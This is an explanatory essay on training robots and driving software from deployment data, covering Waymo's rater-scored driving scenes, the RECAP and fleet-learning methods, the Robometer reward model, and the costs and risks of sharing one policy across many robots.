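People can also judge driving without a world model, by rating possible paths through a recorded road scene. The robotaxi company Waymo has published a dataset for this purpose, described in *WOD-E2E* (2025), with 4,021 scenes of about 11 seconds each, or about 12 hours in total. Waymo selected situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that refers to driving time, finding 12 hours of them would take at least 40,000 hours of driving.

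Waymo uses the ratings to test driving software. The software plans a path for a scene, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how well that path agrees with the raters' preferences. Measuring only the distance from the recorded car's path would often be unfair, because a scene can have more than one good path. For example, stopping behind a fallen cyclist and passing at a wide distance may both be sensible, but the recorded driver could do only one.

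Raters judge candidate paths drawn through a recorded scene, so no car has to drive them. A rater can reject a path that runs into a crowd without putting anyone at risk. One recording can support many candidate paths, so collecting more ratings doesn't require more driving. The ratings could train a reward model as other preferences do, though Waymo presents them as a way to evaluate driving.

The weakness is that nothing in a recording reacts to the candidate path. If the path moves into a gap in the next lane, the rater has to guess whether the driver behind the gap would have braked to make room or sped up to close it, because the recorded car stayed in its own lane. Small steering errors raise a similar problem. Within a second or two, they would put the car in a position from which nobody recorded the road, and the ratings can't show whether it would recover.

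A world model could in principle predict the other driver's response if its recordings show people responding to similar manoeuvres. The DROPJ experiments could not test this, because the other cars in the game followed the track by a fixed rule and did not react to the learner. To find out how real drivers respond, a company eventually has to test the car in traffic, under the kind of supervision that failed in Tempe.

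## Robot fleets that learn while they work

A robot that packs boxes for a customer produces rollouts whether or not anyone trains on them. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "data flywheel" in which recordings from working robots are used to improve a shared policy, which then goes back to every robot. They trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. Robot time is often the largest part of the cost formula, but it would be almost free if a flywheel like this ran by itself.

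### Scoring actions by the time they save

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^*_{0.6}$*, describe the method, RECAP. It starts with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, which then learns each job like this:

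1. The policy copies demonstrations of the job.
2. The robot attempts the job, sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from all the recordings to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
4. Software uses these estimates to tag each recorded action as good or bad, and the policy trains on the tagged recordings.
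5. The new policy makes the next round of attempts.

Each time step costs the robot one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The value *V* of a moment is the expected total from there to the end. When an attempt is going well, that is roughly minus the number of steps left. An action's score, called its advantage, compares the values 50 steps apart, which is about a second of motion:

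$$
A_t = -50 + V_{t+50} - V_t
$$

Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 1,000 steps from finishing a box. If the estimate falls to 920 a second later, after 50 steps, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, and the advantage is 30. If the robot instead fumbles the cardboard and the estimate rises to 1,010 in those 50 steps, the advantage is −60.

The software usually tags about 40% of the robot's actions as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, it tagged only the top 10% because the policy already succeeded often but was slow. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive tag, much as PrefPI's policy receives its preferred one. Operators' corrections are also tagged as positive, though Amin and colleagues note that even experts intervene inconsistently and can't teach subtleties such as speed.

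### What the attempts bought

The gains below are relative to the policy trained on demonstrations of the job. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Job | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
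| Cardboard boxes | 1,200 | 720 | throughput doubled |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | about 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

The paper contradicts itself on the last two rows. Its appendix describes the 1,200 box attempts as demonstrations, and its main text describes the collar experiment as 1,200 attempts with no corrections.

The box attempts took at most 320 hours of robot time, with a limit of ten minutes each, and the espresso attempts took at most 47 hours, with a limit of 200 seconds each. Afterwards, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues did not test whether spending the same hours on extra demonstrations would have helped as much.

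The 300 T-shirt rollouts used to evaluate each policy were also used to train the next one. The box robots came closest to learning while they worked, since they practised in a factory that used the boxes for real packaging.

### Ninety-six robots packing phones

Corrections become harder to supply as a fleet grows. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained policies on demonstrations and corrections. On stool assembly, these policies succeeded 80% of the time with eight robots but only 63% with sixteen, possibly because people couldn't watch that many robots closely enough.

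They then stopped collecting corrections and let the robots learn from their own successes, an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If *J* is the policy's chance of success and *π* gives the probability of each action,

$$
\frac{\nabla J}{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi(a_t) \;\middle|\; \text{success}\right]
$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the network's weights. By the formula, making the actions in successful rollouts more likely also raises the success rate. This holds for small updates based on the current policy's successes, but stored recordings also include successes of older versions. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, copying all stored successes equally lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 64.2%.

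The full method uses failures to decide which successes to copy most. Software takes about three seconds from near the end of a failed attempt and finds the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts by comparing camera images and joint positions. The policy then trains on those stretches more often. For example, if one robot topples the lid of a phone box, the policy gets extra training on lids that other robots placed correctly. With this addition, the 16 robots reached 86.7%.

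Yu and colleagues tested the policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 trials per task:

| Task | Robots training | Before | After | People steering the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plug in a charger and move the phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screw a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
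| Pack a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Larger fleets did much better on phone packing. Four robots finished at 50.8% and eight at 70.8%, both below where they started, while 32 reached 92.5% and 64 reached 95.0%. The difference between 95.0% and the final 98.3% could be luck. Every run lasted seven to eight hours, so larger fleets also collected more data. Sixteen robots might have matched 96 if they had practised six times as long, but nobody tested this.

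Yu and colleagues also tested their own version of RECAP, which reached only 75.0% on phone packing. This result is weak evidence about which method is better, because their RECAP policy had one round of training with 458 new recordings, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts.

### The labour that remained

Those 9,834 attempts took just under seven hours, excluding lunch. The robots had 30 faults, including network failures, dead batteries and joint problems, but these took up only 1.3% of robot time. The robots lost much more time sitting idle. On average only 65 of the 96 were moving, and many of the others were presumably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

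Operators reset every scene, labelled every attempt and watched for danger. The paper does not report how many there were. If resetting and labelling took one minute per attempt, the day's work would take 164 person-hours, enough to keep 24 people busy throughout.

The earlier corrections also took substantial human time. For phone packing, that stage produced 978 successful recordings, and people were steering for 58% of the recorded time. At two to three minutes per recording, they steered for 19 to 29 hours, on top of the time spent on the original demonstrations.

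The robots also worked at a single collection site, where a packed phone had to be unpacked for the next attempt. The run is good evidence that a fleet can learn from its own successes, but the robots were not doing useful work when they produced the rollouts.

### When nearly every attempt succeeds

Both methods learn mainly from success and failure labels, which become less informative as the robots improve. At 50% success, a label carries one bit of information. At 98.3%, it averages 0.12 bits, because almost every label is the same. A comparison between two successful attempts can still carry a full bit.

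A large fleet can partly make up for how rarely each robot fails. At the phone packers' pace, a single robot that fails once in 60 attempts would fail about every four hours, while the whole fleet would record a failure every two and a half minutes. But more failures don't help the policy distinguish a careful success from a careless one. Wan and colleagues point out that robot behaviour varies in progress, safety and quality, which a single success label can't show.

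RECAP rewards speed by subtracting a point for every time step. Amin and colleagues' raters also judged several aspects of quality, but the team merged these judgments into one success label. In the collar experiment, a stricter definition of success was enough to remove a specific fault. This works when someone can state the standard as a rule, such as "collar facing up". Comparisons are more useful for qualities such as neatness.

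A fleet's recordings already exist, so comparing them requires no new rollouts. In Yu and colleagues' method, the comparisons could be used to choose which successes the policy copies most often, though neither team tested this. But watching 1,000 pairs of typical phone-packing attempts at normal speed would take 107 hours, so it would make sense to compare short clips of the difficult steps or train a model to do most of the judging.

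### Reusing a judge across robots

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained such a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They generated the comparisons automatically from information already in the recordings, ranking a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the requested task above an attempt at a different task, and a video played forwards above one that partly runs backwards. The model also learned to estimate progress at each moment.

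To test how well its scores transferred, Liang and colleagues used 976 new recordings from three institutions. These covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from the training data. They measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

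| Training | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly. The best rival model scored 0.50. Adding comparisons barely changed how well the model tracked progress within a successful attempt, so they mainly helped it rank one attempt against another.

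Robometer's scores also worked as a reward on a real robot arm. Within 45 minutes of practice, success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%, and people only had to reset the scene. Robometer transferred less well to some other tasks and data. At detecting failures in unfamiliar scenes, it averaged 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 for folding towels. On another collection of robot failures, its ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on that collection, so a company would probably still need to train it on some of its own recordings.

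Robometer is better evidence for reusing judgments about success than about quality. Its comparisons mostly trained it to identify which attempt got further with the right task, and nobody asked people which of two successful folds looked neater. It also receives only eight frames at a time. Spread over a typical phone-packing attempt, the frames would be 27 seconds apart, so the model could easily miss a phone scraping against the box. Liang and colleagues add that it can't sense contact forces and has no training in recognising dangerous states. A company could fine-tune it on human comparisons of quality, but would have to test whether the new judgments carried over to other robots.

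### When rollouts pay for themselves

A deployed robot's rollouts are free only if its work is worth more than it costs. If a rollout costs *c* to run and label, a finished job is worth *v*, a failed one costs *L* to put right, and the success rate is *s*, the net cost of a rollout is

$$
c - s\,v + (1-s)\,L
$$

In an invented example, a rollout costs $1.00, a packed phone earns $1.20 and a failure costs $3.00. At 79.2% success, where the phone-packing policy started, each rollout would lose 67 cents on average. At 98.3%, it would earn 13 cents. The rollouts would break even at a success rate of about 95%, so the company would have to pay for most of the improvement before they made a profit.

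Robots that learn while doing useful work also need fewer resets. In a factory, a finished box moves on and the next flat sheet takes its place, though someone still has to clear up after failures. A fleet also spreads fixed costs across many robots. Yu and colleagues' 96 robots shared one training system and six servers, and the finished policies worked on robots that had not been used in training.

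However, the data robots produce while working mostly records familiar behaviour. A customer paying to have phones packed has little reason to tolerate experiments. Amin and colleagues rely on random variation and human corrections to find new solutions. Deployment therefore does little to solve the coverage problem described earlier.

### One update reaches every robot

When robots share a policy, an update that makes it worse reaches every robot as efficiently as one that improves it. In the four-robot run, training lowered the policy's success rate from 79% to 51%. RECAP's first round of box training also lowered throughput, though the second round raised it.

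If an update cut the phone packers' success rate from 98% to 90%, the fleet would produce about two extra failures a minute. A single robot would take around 50 minutes to produce one extra failure. The problem would also show up sooner in the fleet, because it completes 100 attempts in about four minutes. A company could limit the damage by trying each update on four robots first, but 100 attempts would then take an hour and three quarters.

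Faults that the labels miss are harder to contain. If a robot presses a phone into its box hard enough to weaken the screen, an operator may still record a success. Yu and colleagues' method would then treat that motion as an example to copy, and the next update could teach it to all 96 robots.
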